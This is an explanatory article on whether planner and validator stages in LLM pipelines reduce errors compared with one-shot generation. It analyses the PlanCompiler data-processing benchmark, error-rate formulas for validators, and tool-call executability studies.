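# Do Planners and Validators Reduce Errors? Measuring Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines Against One-Shot Generation

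## One-shot generation, planners and validators: what is being compared

A large language model (LLM) can write instructions for other software, such as database queries, calls to external tools or lines of code. Many requests need several such operations in the right order, and developers have two broad ways of getting them. In one-shot (or single-pass) generation, the model writes the full sequence at once and the software runs it unchanged. In a multi-stage pipeline, separate components plan the work, carry it out and check it along the way. The pipeline needs more model calls and more time, which developers usually justify by claiming that the checks stop mistakes before they reach the final result. That claim is hard to test because a pipeline differs from one-shot generation in several ways besides the checking.

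A shop manager might want last year's revenue from repeat customers, by region, largest first. This takes eight operations on two tables: load the orders, drop duplicate rows, keep last year's orders, attach each customer's region from the customer table, keep customers with more than one order, multiply price by quantity, add up by region, and sort. In one-shot generation, the model writes all eight as a single script. If the script attaches the regions through the wrong column, the remaining four operations run on bad rows, and the manager receives a table that looks normal but has wrong numbers.

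The pipeline version first lists the eight steps and their inputs. It then checks whether every column exists and whether every step uses a table that an earlier step produces. Next, it runs the operations one at a time, with a check after each. Checking that attaching regions does not increase the number of rows would expose many bad joins before the totals are computed. In Harikumar's *PlanCompiler* (2026), a system close to this design, a model plans with operations from a fixed registry, and ordinary software checks the types and connections before anything runs.

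### Planner, executor, validator

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. The planner stage splits a task into ordered steps before any of them runs, and the executor stage runs them. Splitting a task into smaller steps is called decomposition, and a system can do this without checking anything.

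A validator is any component that inspects a plan, a step or a result and can reject it, ask for a retry or return feedback. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a generic validator as a function that scores a proposed step between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is above some threshold. The score can come from the model re-examining its own work, from an external program such as a test suite, or from a combination. Combining validators does not make them independent. Cai and colleagues give the example of a flawed unit test that mirrors a flawed assumption in the generated code, so the error passes both. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) systematically reviews formal checks on agents' plans and is organised around specification, verification and enforcement.

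The kind of validator affects both reliability and the number of model calls. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) separates gates from judges. A gate is ordinary program logic, such as a type check or a compiler. It needs no model call and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses any error its rule does not cover. For example, a type check will pass a join on the wrong column if that column has the right type. A judge is a language model, and it can assess questions that no simple rule settles, such as whether the eight steps would answer the manager's request. It needs a model call, and it can accept errors or reject correct work. Afoud and Wu also use the term guard for loop control that does not check correctness, such as a rule against running the same action twice.

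When a validator flags a problem, the pipeline can respond in three ways. It can reject the output and deliver nothing. It can retry, with the model starting over without being told what went wrong. Or it can give the model feedback, anything from an error message to the correct value, to use in a revision. Developers often combine these, limiting the number of retries and having the pipeline refuse to answer once it reaches the limit.

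### How step errors add up

The argument for checking in the middle of a task is that errors compound over steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the eight table operations all succeed 92.3% of the time, and 20 steps all succeed 81.8% of the time. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln s / ln p. The success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and at 693 steps with 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. A check that repaired half of all step errors and raised no false alarms would increase the 20-step success rate from 81.8% to 90.5%.

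This arithmetic assumes that step accuracy is constant, steps are independent and nothing later corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration under those assumptions. Real runs differ from it in several ways.

Tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that steps never fail in 90% of tasks and fail 10% of the time in the rest. Average step accuracy is still 99%, but 91.2% of 20-step tasks succeed, which is more than if the failures were spread evenly across tasks. Retries therefore go mostly to the tasks most likely to fail again.

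Making a task longer can also lower accuracy, even on its opening steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models and compared the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer task. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared opening each time. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the effect. If this holds more widely, giving an executor one short piece of a job could improve its work before any validation.

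Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan, had them keep a running sum of values from a dictionary, and planted wrong answers in the record of previous turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current systems than it did for the non-reasoning models of 2025.

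*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows how far off the simple formula can be. Pai and Xian had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, compute MD5, a standard cryptographic checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula gives a 14% chance of success. In the main set of runs, 34 produced a checksum and 21 of those were right, or 62%. Another 71 runs produced none, some of them aborted development runs, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. Under the formula, these two success rates imply about 99.75% and 99.2% accuracy per call, so a difference of about half a percentage point per call separates a system that usually works from one that usually fails. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and no successful run did, so the errors were not random.

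Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault tended to come early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was on record before the failure, but the agents didn't use it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool raised a flag in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often a flag rescues a run. The results do suggest that validators often have evidence they could use to catch errors, and that the pipeline must also correct the errors they flag.

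### What a validator repairs and what it breaks

Five rates determine what a round of checking does to the final results. Let E be the error rate before checking. The catch rate d is the share of wrong outputs that the validator flags, and the repair rate r is the share of flagged wrong outputs that end up correct. The false alarm rate f is the share of correct outputs that the validator flags, and the breakage rate b is the share of flagged correct outputs that end up wrong. The error rate after checking is then

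E(1 − dr) + (1 − E)fb

A wrong output gets fixed with probability dr, where d is the chance that the validator flags it and r is the chance that the revision then repairs it. A correct output becomes wrong with probability fb, the chance f that the validator flags it times the chance b that the revision then breaks it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity for a pipeline that checks chemical claims against databases. Before correction, 22% of the molecular formulas that the models committed to were wrong. With a catch rate of 82% and a repair rate of 97%, the repair term alone gives an error rate of 4.5% after correction, close to the observed rate of about 4%.

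Their validator could return the right answer, but one with less favourable rates may barely reduce errors. Suppose 10% of 1,000 results are initially wrong (E). The validator flags 60% of the wrong results (d) and 10% of the correct ones (f). Revision repairs 50% of the flagged wrong results (r) and breaks 30% of the flagged correct ones (b). Of the 100 wrong results, the validator flags 60 and revision repairs 30. Of the 900 correct results, it flags 90 and revision breaks 27. Errors fall from 100 to 97. The validator's log would contain 30 real repairs, but a manager would hardly notice a difference in the results.

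Changing one rate at a time shows where the room for improvement lies (expected numbers per 1,000 tasks):

| Case | Wrong before | Repaired | Broken | Wrong after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rates as above | 100 | 30 | 27 | 97 |
| No false alarms | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Every error flagged | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Every flagged error repaired | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| Initial error rate of 25% | 250 | 75 | 22.5 | 197.5 |
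| Initial error rate of 5% | 50 | 15 | 28.5 | 63.5 |

Removing false alarms helps more here than catching every error. This favours gates for any requirement a gate can check. For example, a script that fails to compile is certainly wrong, so flagging it doesn't put a correct result at risk.

Checking reduces errors only if E·dr is greater than (1 − E)·fb, which means that dr/fb must exceed the ratio of correct to wrong results before checking. In the example, that ratio is 9 and dr/fb is 10, so checking reduces errors slightly. With an initial error rate of 5%, the ratio is 19, and the same validator adds more errors than it removes. It breaks even at an initial error rate of 9.1%.

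Several groups reached this condition in different ways in 2026. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that when 95% of initial answers are correct, even repairing every wrong answer can't make up for breaking more than one in 19 of the correct ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly and so have few errors to fix and many correct answers to lose. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) turns the condition into a rule for when to repair answers to financial questions: the expected share of missing or incorrect facts must be at least the damage rate divided by the sum of the damage and recovery rates. The rule depends on averages measured beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee the right choice for an individual question.

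The condition can also be stated using only the flagged outputs. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows that replacing flagged answers reduces errors only if the proportion of flags that are correct exceeds b/(r + b). In the example, 40% of flags are correct and the threshold is 37.5%. The paper's own experiment tested an old, weak model on school arithmetic. The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 87.6% of those flags were correct. Retries repaired 58 answers and broke 50, a net gain of eight that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Because the repair rate was only 12.3%, even a very precise detector could do little to reduce errors.

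An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many answers an added step corrected and how many it spoiled. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 then corrected 32 of its wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its correct ones. When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions instead, it corrected 263 and spoiled 10. Neither test involved a validator, but the same counts apply to one, and the results show that the rates depend on the particular combination of models, inputs and tasks. To measure these rates, an evaluator has to record whether each result was correct before and after the intervention.

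One rate also cannot substitute for the others. For formation energies, a measure of a compound's stability, Polat and colleagues added a detector that flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For one model, the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, and because it supplied no reference value, only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct.

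*Odds Law* (2026) proves that when a validator can only reject outputs, the odds that an accepted output is correct equal the original odds multiplied by the rate at which the validator accepts correct outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the worked example that factor is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and the share of errors among delivered results drops from 10% to 4.7%. But 150 tasks now have no result, so the end-to-end error rate, the share of all tasks whose final result is wrong or missing, rises from 10% to 19%. An accountant may well prefer a blank to a wrong figure, but a blank is no better in a process that needs every row. A fair comparison therefore has to count wrong and missing results separately as well as together.

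### Other explanations for a pipeline's gain

If a pipeline ends with fewer errors than one-shot generation on the same tasks, the validator is one of at least seven possible causes. To separate its effect from the others, experimenters have to carefully choose the arms, which are the system versions being compared.

- Decomposition: smaller steps may be easier to get right whether or not anything checks them.
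- Extra attempts: a retry is another draw from the model, and it will sometimes succeed even if the flags are random, which is why some experiments include a resampling control with equal attempts and no feedback.
- Extra computation: the pipeline may generate several times as much text, and a single pass with the same allowance might do as well.
- Information: the planner or validator may see column names, test results or reference data that the one-shot arm never receives.
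- A different model: a stronger model in the planner's or judge's role brings its own ability to the task.
- Chance: the same system can score differently when it repeats the same tasks, and a small gap may be no more than that.

Experiments can separate the effect of a validator's flags from the effect of extra attempts. On 400 development questions, Hegde found that accuracy rose by 4.8 points when the model retried the flagged answers, and fell by 2.7 points when it retried equally many answers picked at random. The flags were therefore informative on those questions, but Hegde did not repeat the comparison on the test questions. Polat and colleagues, by contrast, got fewer errors on formation energies by drawing eight answers and ranking them (21% wrong) than by checking and correcting (24%). The eight draws took about eight times the baseline number of model calls, and the correction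 loop about 1.75 times. Cai and colleagues count evaluation at matched budgets among the field's central open problems.

These explanations are hard to separate in the pilot study by Afoud and Wu. On multi-step retrieval questions, an agent with no verification answered none of its ten, and a version with gates but no planner answered eight. The ten were five questions run twice, and the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the effective score was four out of five. The version with gates also had guards, including one that refused to repeat an identical action, and the unverified agent had ended up calling the same tool over and over. Afoud and Wu therefore do not attribute the difference to the gates. When they added a planner and checks on its plans to the verified version, it answered one of ten. Four subtasks had to share a budget of twelve steps, and a wrong answer to one subtask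 passed every check and became the premise of the next. None of the pilot's five versions combined a planner with a validator that compared the subtasks with one another, so the study cannot show whether a planner would have helped through that interaction.

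## Data-processing workflows: 300 tasks with and without a planner and validator

Harikumar's *PlanCompiler*, from April 2026, uses a planner and a validator for table-processing tasks much like the shop manager's request. The pipeline succeeded on 278 of 300 tasks. Writing Python in one pass, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 202 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 187. Harikumar's details about the failures show that the validator did not produce this gap.

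### From a request to a program

In PlanCompiler, the language model writes no Python. It picks operations from a registry of 25, such as reading a CSV file, filtering rows or storing a table in SQLite, a small database that lives in a single file. Each operation, or node, has an input type, an output type, a list of required parameters and a ready-made Python function. The planner, GPT-4o-mini, receives the request and the descriptions of all the nodes. In a single call it returns a plan that lists the nodes to use, their parameters and the edges, meaning the connections between nodes. Ordinary code repairs edges automatically, and the validator then runs seven checks:

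| Check | What the plan must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Node existence | Every operation is in the registry |
| Edge validity | Every connection joins two operations that are in the plan |
| Type compatibility | Each operation's output type fits the next one's input type |
| Acyclicity | No operation depends on its own output |
| No orphans | No operation is disconnected from the rest |
| Input arity | No operation receives more inputs than it can take |
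| Required parameters | Every required setting is present |

One of Harikumar's examples is a request to read a CSV file, keep the rows with a salary above 40,000, store them in SQLite, query them and export the result to CSV. The plan has five nodes. CSVParser turns a file path into a table, and DataFilter applies the condition `salary > 40000` and returns the filtered table. SQLiteConnector stores that table and returns a database handle, an open connection to the database. QueryEngine uses the handle to run an SQL query and returns a table, which CSVExporter writes to a file. Each node's output type fits the next node's input, so the plan passes. The compiler then copies the five functions into a Python file and adds code to call them in order.

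If the planner had put SQLiteReader after SQLiteConnector, the plan would have failed the third check, because SQLiteConnector outputs a handle and SQLiteReader expects the path of an existing database file. According to Harikumar's project page, *Deterministic Compilation for Structured LLM Workflows*, the system rejects such a plan, logs the error and runs nothing.

If the condition were `salary > 4000`, the plan would pass all seven checks, but the output would contain the wrong rows. The validator checks whether required parameters are present, but it doesn't check their values, the content of the SQL query or whether the sequence does what the user wanted.

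PlanCompiler would fail on the shop manager's request because the request joins two tables. The registry contains a join, but the current validator and execution code handle only a single stream of data. All 300 benchmark tasks are single sequences.

### The benchmark and its results

Harikumar built six sets of 50 tasks on seven small data files of 10 to 50 rows each. Sets A to D contain progressively longer pipelines. Set E tests column types, missing values and the form of aggregated output, and Set F tests round trips through SQLite. The two baseline models received the task description and wrote a Python program with no registry and no checks. Every system ran each task three times at temperature zero, which minimizes variation in a model's output. A task counted as a success only if all three runs passed. GPT-4.1's results still varied between runs, so success under this rule depends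 on consistency as well as accuracy.

| Set | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PlanCompiler: rejected by validator | PlanCompiler: passed checks, failed task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: 3–5 operations | 50 | 38 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 5–8 operations | 50 | 36 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 8–10 operations | 44 | 34 | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| D: 10 or more | 48 | 38 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| E: schema traps | 44 | 20 | 26 | 2 | 4 |
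| F: SQL round trips | 42 | 36 | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| All 300 | 278 | 202 | 187 | 9 | 13 |

Claude did better than PlanCompiler only on Set F, by three tasks, a margin too small to rule out chance. Five of PlanCompiler's eight failures on that set were rejections.

The success criteria test the form of the output more than its content. A task can require that a file exists, that a table has an exact column name or number of rows, that a column is sorted correctly, or that the program prints certain text. None of these criteria checks whether the numbers in a table are correct. A table with wrong revenue totals can pass, while a table with correct counts fails if its column is named `frequency` instead of `count`. Harikumar added the sorting criterion because a pipeline could otherwise sort in the wrong direction and still pass. The true error rates could therefore be higher or lower than the reported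 ones for any of the three systems.

The baselines did not fail more often on longer pipelines. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks and 76% of the longest. If errors had compounded at a constant rate per step, a 76% success rate at four steps would have fallen to about 50% at ten. Claude did better on the longest tasks, in Set D, than on the shortest, in Set A. This suggests that most baseline errors arose at particular points, such as naming an output column, rather than building up step by step. The flat success rates don't fit well with the project page's explanation that many baseline failures come from models losing track of early column names as pipelines get longer.

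### Why the validator could not have raised the success count

PlanCompiler failed 22 tasks. In 13 of them, the plan passed every check and the program ran without an error, but the output missed a criterion. Harikumar traces all 13 to the same cause. The tasks needed counts by group, and the registry has an Aggregator node that does this and always names its result `count`. The planner instead wrote the grouping and counting in SQL for QueryEngine, so the resulting column was named `COUNT(*)` and the task failed.

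In the other nine, the validator rejected the plan because of a type mismatch after SQLiteConnector. Seven of these plans contained the SQLiteReader mistake described above. The other two passed the database handle straight to a node that needs a table.

The validator cannot have contributed to any of the 278 successes. When it rejected a plan, the pipeline did not return the error message to the planner or let it try again, and the benchmark counted the task as a failure. Without the validator, the rejected plans would have gone on to the compiler. At worst, all nine tasks would still have failed, and if any had run correctly, the count would have gone up. The 278 successful tasks would have run exactly as before, since the checks change nothing in a plan that passes.

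The error formula from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. Rejection repairs nothing, so the repair rate r is 0. A correct plan that the validator rejects ends as a missing result, so the breakage rate b is 1. The end-to-end error rate after checking is then

E + (1 − E)f

which can never be lower than E, the error rate before checking. The argument holds for any validator that can only reject, however accurate it is.

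Harikumar did not run the rejected plans to see whether any worked, so the false alarm rate f may not have been zero. An earlier version of the type check rejected valid plans in which Logger, a node that accepts and passes on data of any type, came before a node that needs a specific type.

Retries could have let the validator raise the success rate. The nine tasks were run three times each, and only 12 of the 27 runs ended in a rejection. The validator can have rejected all three plans for at most one task, so for at least eight of the nine, the same planner with the same prompt also produced a plan that passed. Asking again would probably have rescued several of them, even without telling the planner what was wrong. But rescuing all nine would have added only three percentage points to the success rate, and PlanCompiler already led GPT-4.1 by 25 points.

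*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of switching validators on and off, and also found little difference. It used GPT-4o-mini, the same model that PlanCompiler uses as its planner, with PydanticAI, a Python library that checks model outputs against a declared format. The test covered 15 tasks of each of three kinds, with three repeats, and scored quality from 0 to 1. Adding validators with task-specific rules left the score for database queries at 0.867 and raised the scores for answers to policy questions from 0.966 to 0.973 and for support-request decisions from 0.920 to 0.933.

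Shapiro and colleagues call these small gains, but ordinary variation between runs could account for them. The average number of model calls was 1.00 whether the validators were on or off, so the validators sent nothing back for another try. All the outputs already had the right format, and the validators flagged little in the content. Format checks also missed many errors in the main experiment, which covered six software setups. In the extraction of data from invoices and complaints, 642 of the 1,194 outputs in a valid format scored below 0.99.

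### A known failure in place of a silent one

A validator that only rejects output can still help users who, like the accountant, prefer a blank to a wrong figure. The nine rejections left an error message, whereas the 13 tasks that passed the checks but still failed left a finished file with nothing to mark it as faulty.

PlanCompiler delivered results for 291 of the 300 tasks, and 13 of those results (4.5%) were wrong. If the nine rejected tasks had also produced wrong files, 22 of 300 results (7.3%) would have been wrong. The validator therefore reduced the share of wrong results from 7.3% to 4.5% at most. The real benefit was probably smaller, because a function that expects a table usually crashes when it receives a database handle, and the user would have seen that failure even without a validator.

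The validator stops the job before any operation runs, whereas a script that crashes at step six may already have overwritten a database table at step three. The benchmark's scoring doesn't count this protection because its files are disposable, but a company running such jobs on live data might value it more than a few points of success rate.

PlanCompiler as a whole produced fewer silent errors than GPT-4.1. Harikumar attributes about 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures, or roughly 44 tasks, to a wrongly named count column. In those tasks, the program could finish normally and deliver an unusable file. The reduction came from the Aggregator node's fixed output name rather than from the seven checks, which don't cover output names.

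### Where the gain came from

The pipeline and the baselines each made one model call per run, so extra attempts cannot explain PlanCompiler's lead either. The lead could come from one or more of the other differences between them, which the experiment varied together.

PlanCompiler's node functions set many details in advance that a model writing free code has to get right each time. Column naming matters most, and GPT-4.1 failed roughly 44 tasks because of it. If GPT-4.1 had passed all of those tasks, its score would have risen from 202 to about 246, and PlanCompiler's lead would have shrunk from 76 tasks to about 32.

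Those failures reflect on the model only if the task texts gave the required name, and many seem not to have. Harikumar calls the task descriptions sparse when discussing Claude's failures. GPT-4.1 chose names such as `occurrences`, `frequency` and `total`, and GPT-4o-mini kept the database's default name when it wrote its own SQL. The models would be unlikely to do either so often if the task texts had included "name the column `count`". For any task that left the name open, the baselines had to guess it, while PlanCompiler had it built into a template.

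Other conventions had the same effect. Many tasks required schema validation, including 92% of those in Set E, where PlanCompiler's lead was largest. Claude often wrote a validation step that stopped the program when it found a problem in the data. That is a reasonable reading of "validate", but Claude failed these tasks because the benchmark required the program to note the problem and continue.

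About 15% of GPT-4.1's failures came from calls written for an older version of SQLAlchemy, a database library, than the one on the test machine. Harikumar had written the node functions to work in that environment, whereas the baseline models were not told which version was installed.

**Information in the prompt.** The planner's input was 2,889 tokens (word fragments) longer per task than GPT-4.1's, or 963 tokens longer for each of the three runs. The difference was the same in all six sets, which is consistent with a fixed block of node descriptions and instructions. The baselines' prompts did not include this text, which lists the available operations and what they need.

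Automatic edge repair before validation corrects some mistakes in the plan. One-shot code got no such correction, and the reported results do not separate the effect of edge repair from that of the templates.

PlanCompiler's planner used a smaller and cheaper model than the baselines, which probably put it at a disadvantage. Harikumar argues that being able to use a cheap model is part of the result, and the costs support this. Model calls for the whole benchmark cost $0.36 with PlanCompiler, $2.14 with GPT-4.1 and $18.39 with Claude. Because the systems used different models, the comparison does not show how much the design adds for any one model.

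The blog post *The LLM-as-Compiler Pattern* (tianpan.co, 2026) misses this and attributes the whole gap to architecture, claiming that both approaches "use the same model". It also combines Claude's 62% success rate with GPT-4.1's cost per success, so its baseline doesn't match any system that was tested.

Harikumar designed the benchmark tasks to match PlanCompiler's registry, and says so. PlanCompiler fails any request that its registry does not cover, while free code can attempt anything. Some share of real users' requests would fall outside the registry, and PlanCompiler's success rate would drop by at least that share.

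### The same idea with one model in every arm

*DataFlow-Harness* (He, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared four arms that all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model attempted 12 data-processing tasks, ten times each. In two arms it wrote free-form Python scripts, one with access to the source code of a data-processing platform and one without. In the other two it built a pipeline from the platform's registered operations, and the system accepted a change only if the pipeline had no loops and neighbouring operations had compatible data fields.

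| Arm | Successful runs out of 120 |
|---|---:|
| Free scripts | 110 (91.7%) |
| Free scripts, with the platform's source code | 113 (94.2%) |
| Registered operations, with validation | 100 (83.3%) |
| Registered operations, with validation and written guidance | 112 (93.3%) |

The arm with only a registry and a structural validator came last, behind free code. Adding written guidance on choosing and combining operations recovered the loss, but a developer could also give that guidance to a model that writes scripts. The ranking is weak evidence because there were only 12 tasks, and a single task that failed every time could account for a difference of ten runs. Both pipeline arms had validation switched on, so this experiment cannot isolate the validator's effect either.

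He and colleagues also tested the four arms on a harder job, extracting question-and-answer pairs from textbooks. Of the pairs that free scripts extracted, 62% were correct without access to the source code and 89% with it, with no validator involved. Registered operations reached 78% without guidance and 97% with it. The platform already had operations for reading PDF files and recovering page layouts, so finding and using good components seems to have mattered a great deal. These figures do not come from repeated runs.

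Whether a registry helps can depend on the quality of its fixed operations. In *From Abstraction to Action* (2026), GPT-5.1 twice wrote a library of operations for carrying out instructions on a game-like board, under the same setup, and then solved the tasks with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.816 with one library and 0.700 with the other, compared with 0.757 using unrestricted Python. The lower-scoring library wrongly treated the board as a rectangular grid, and every program built on it inherited the mistake. PlanCompiler's registry suited its benchmark, but a developer who builds a registry for different work can't assume the same gain.

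### The missing arms

Harikumar's data rule out the validator as the source of the gain, but they don't show how much each remaining cause contributed. Testing a few more conditions on the same 300 tasks would help. Having GPT-4o-mini write unrestricted Python would show what the design adds for a fixed model, and using GPT-4.1 as the planner would show whether a stronger model still benefits. Giving the baselines the required column names and library versions would measure how much of the gap came from missing information. Letting the baselines import the node functions in their own scripts would separate the benefit of tested code from the benefit of a restricted plan.

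Evaluating the validator requires two more arms. Running PlanCompiler with the checks off would show which rejections are false alarms and how many bad plans would crash anyway. Adding a retry after each rejection, with the error message in one version and without it in another, would test whether the validator's feedback helps more than a second attempt alone. Harikumar lists a repair loop and a comparison of planner models as future work.

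*Prompt2DAG* (2025) compares four ways of generating data pipelines across 260 attempts. Each method was tested with the same 13 models on the same five business cases, so no method had the advantage of a stronger model. The methods differed mainly in how often they produced a pipeline that would load. Among pipelines that did load, code quality was high for every method.

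## Tool-call sequences: final success and first invalid step give different answers

Harikumar never ran the same planner with its checks switched off, so the data-processing benchmark could not show what the checks added. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, made that comparison for agents that work through a series of tool calls, such as looking up a customer's record and then updating it. They tested four arms, each adding one element to the one before:

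- ReAct, a standard agent loop: the model chooses one call at a time and sees the result before choosing the next.
- Prompt Planning: the model writes a plan first, but nothing makes it follow the plan.
- Plan-Conditioned ReAct: the model receives the plan as an explicit guide during execution.
- Dual-Loop: the model works as in Plan-Conditioned ReAct, but a validator examines the plan before the first call.

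Whether the validator helped depends on what counts as an error. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, GPT-5.4 completed 94% of tasks both when it had to follow an unchecked plan and when the validator had approved the plan. But with the validator, the share of runs in which every call was valid doubled from 47% to 94%.

The validator in this study is a language model acting as a judge. It checks whether each planned tool exists, whether the arguments have the right form, whether each value comes from the request or an earlier step, and whether the tool's preconditions hold. When it rejects a plan, it returns the earliest faulty step it found, and the planner revises the plan. After five rejected plans, the pipeline goes ahead with execution without an approved plan. The validator receives only the plan, not the calls, so an approved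 plan can still lead to an invalid call.

### From a list of calls to an error measure

A separate program that uses no language model scores each run by replaying the agent's calls in order. A call is valid if the tool is available, the arguments fit, every value it refers to exists, the preconditions hold and the simulated environment accepts it. The program needs no reference sequence, so any order of calls that works gets full credit.

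Rezaeian and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an agent that has to delete a contact and knows only the phone number:

1. The agent calls the delete tool with the phone number in the field for the contact's ID. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes.
2. The agent searches for the phone number, and the tool returns the ID.
3. The agent calls the delete tool with that ID, and the contact disappears.

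For a run of T calls, the first-error depth F is the position of the first invalid call, or T + 1 if every call is valid. In this run, T is 3 and F is 1. The final result is correct, so final success Y is 1. An agent that searched first would have finished in two valid calls, with F equal to 3. The other measures build on F, T and Y:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curve | S(k) = Pr(F > k) | Share of all runs that reach call k with no invalid call |
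| Trajectory executability rate | q = Pr(F = T + 1) | Share of runs in which every call is valid |
| Recovery rate | r = Pr(Y = 1, given F ≤ T) | Share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed |
| Normalized depth | average of (F − 1)/T | Average fraction of a run that comes before the first invalid call |

The contact run adds nothing to the survival curve, the executability rate or the normalized depth, because its two valid calls come after the error. Only the recovery rate counts those calls.

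On the survival curve, the two ReAct arms separate at the first call. With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, 95% of ReAct runs got through the first call without an error and 68% got through the fourth. For Plan-Conditioned ReAct the figures were 77% and 42%, so almost a quarter of its runs began with an invalid call. The curve also falls when runs end without an error. Dual-Loop's curve was down to 82% at the fourth call, although 94% of its runs had no errors, so at least 12% of its runs must have finished cleanly in three calls or fewer.

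Final success splits into two parts:

final success = qs + (1 − q)r

Here s is the success rate among clean runs. The term qs is the share of tasks that succeeded without an invalid call, and (1 − q)r is the share that succeeded after one. Two systems can have the same total but very different values for the two terms.

### The same final success, twice as many clean runs

These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the 200 BFCL tasks:

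| Arm | Final success | Executability rate | Runs with an invalid call | Of those, runs that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 0.61 | 0.69 | 61 | 0 |
| Prompt Planning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 44 | 0 |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 0.94 | 0.47 | 106 | 93 |
| Dual-Loop | 0.94 | 0.94 | 12 | 0 |

In the Plan-Conditioned arm, all 94 runs without an invalid call succeeded, as did 93 of the 106 runs with one, so about half of the successes came after an invalid call. In the Dual-Loop arm, every successful run had no invalid calls. The validator prevented invalid calls in runs that would have recovered from them, and the end-to-end error rate stayed at 6%.

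The choice of measure changes the conclusion about both stages. Enforcing the plan cut final failures from 22% to 6% but made the first-error results much worse. Adding the validator more than reversed that decline but left the final success rate unchanged. The validator may still have fixed some runs and broken as many others, since equal totals don't mean that the two arms succeeded on the same tasks.

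Agents in three of the four arms never recovered from an invalid call on these tasks, while agents that followed an unchecked plan recovered 88% of the time. All four arms used the same executor, so the invalid calls themselves probably differed. A plan written before any results are known may lead the agent to make a call before it has the right value, so it passes the phone number in place of the ID, for example. The agent can easily fix that kind of mistake once it sees the error message. If so, the validator mostly removed mistakes that the agent would have corrected anyway. Comparing the causes of the invalid calls across arms would test this.

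The executability gain also deserves less weight because the validator checks for the same kinds of fault that the scoring program counts. Any working validator should improve that measure somewhat, whereas final success is a more independent test.

The other two models showed the same pattern on BFCL. Adding the validator raised GPT-4.1's executability rate from 0.35 to 0.96 and its final success from 0.93 to 0.96. For Llama-4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, executability rose from 0.05 to 0.88 and final success from 0.74 to 0.79. The gains in final success are small enough that chance could explain them.

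Llama-4 with an unchecked plan is the extreme case of success after an invalid call. Of its 200 runs, 190 (95%) contained a call that the environment rejected, and 138 of those still succeeded. The other 10 runs all succeeded, so 93% of the 148 successes came after an invalid call. Its final success rate (0.74) was still clearly higher than that of Llama-4 with a plan it was free to ignore (0.56).

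The findings on ToolSandbox, a benchmark with a simulated user and tools whose results depend on earlier calls, were similar for executability but less favourable for final success. With GPT-5.4, the validator raised the executability rate from 0.48 to 0.94, but final success fell from 0.69 to 0.63. With GPT-4.1, executability rose by 0.61 and final success stayed at 0.62. With Llama-4, executability rose by 0.71, and the validated arm had the highest final success of the model's four arms, at 0.61.

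### No clear benefit in customer service

Rezaeian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow company policy. The advantage disappeared:

| Model | Executability, unchecked plan | Executability, validated plan | Final success, unchecked plan | Final success, validated plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
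| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Final success was lower with the validator for all three models, though the intervals are wide. Rezaeian and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a plan made in advance becomes outdated once the customer replies or the situation changes, a problem that step-by-step replanning is meant to address. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.4 is that the validator had little to prevent, since only 12 of the model's 164 runs with an unchecked plan contained an invalid call. That can't explain the Llama-4 result, because 65 of that model's runs contained an invalid call without the validator and 80 did with it.

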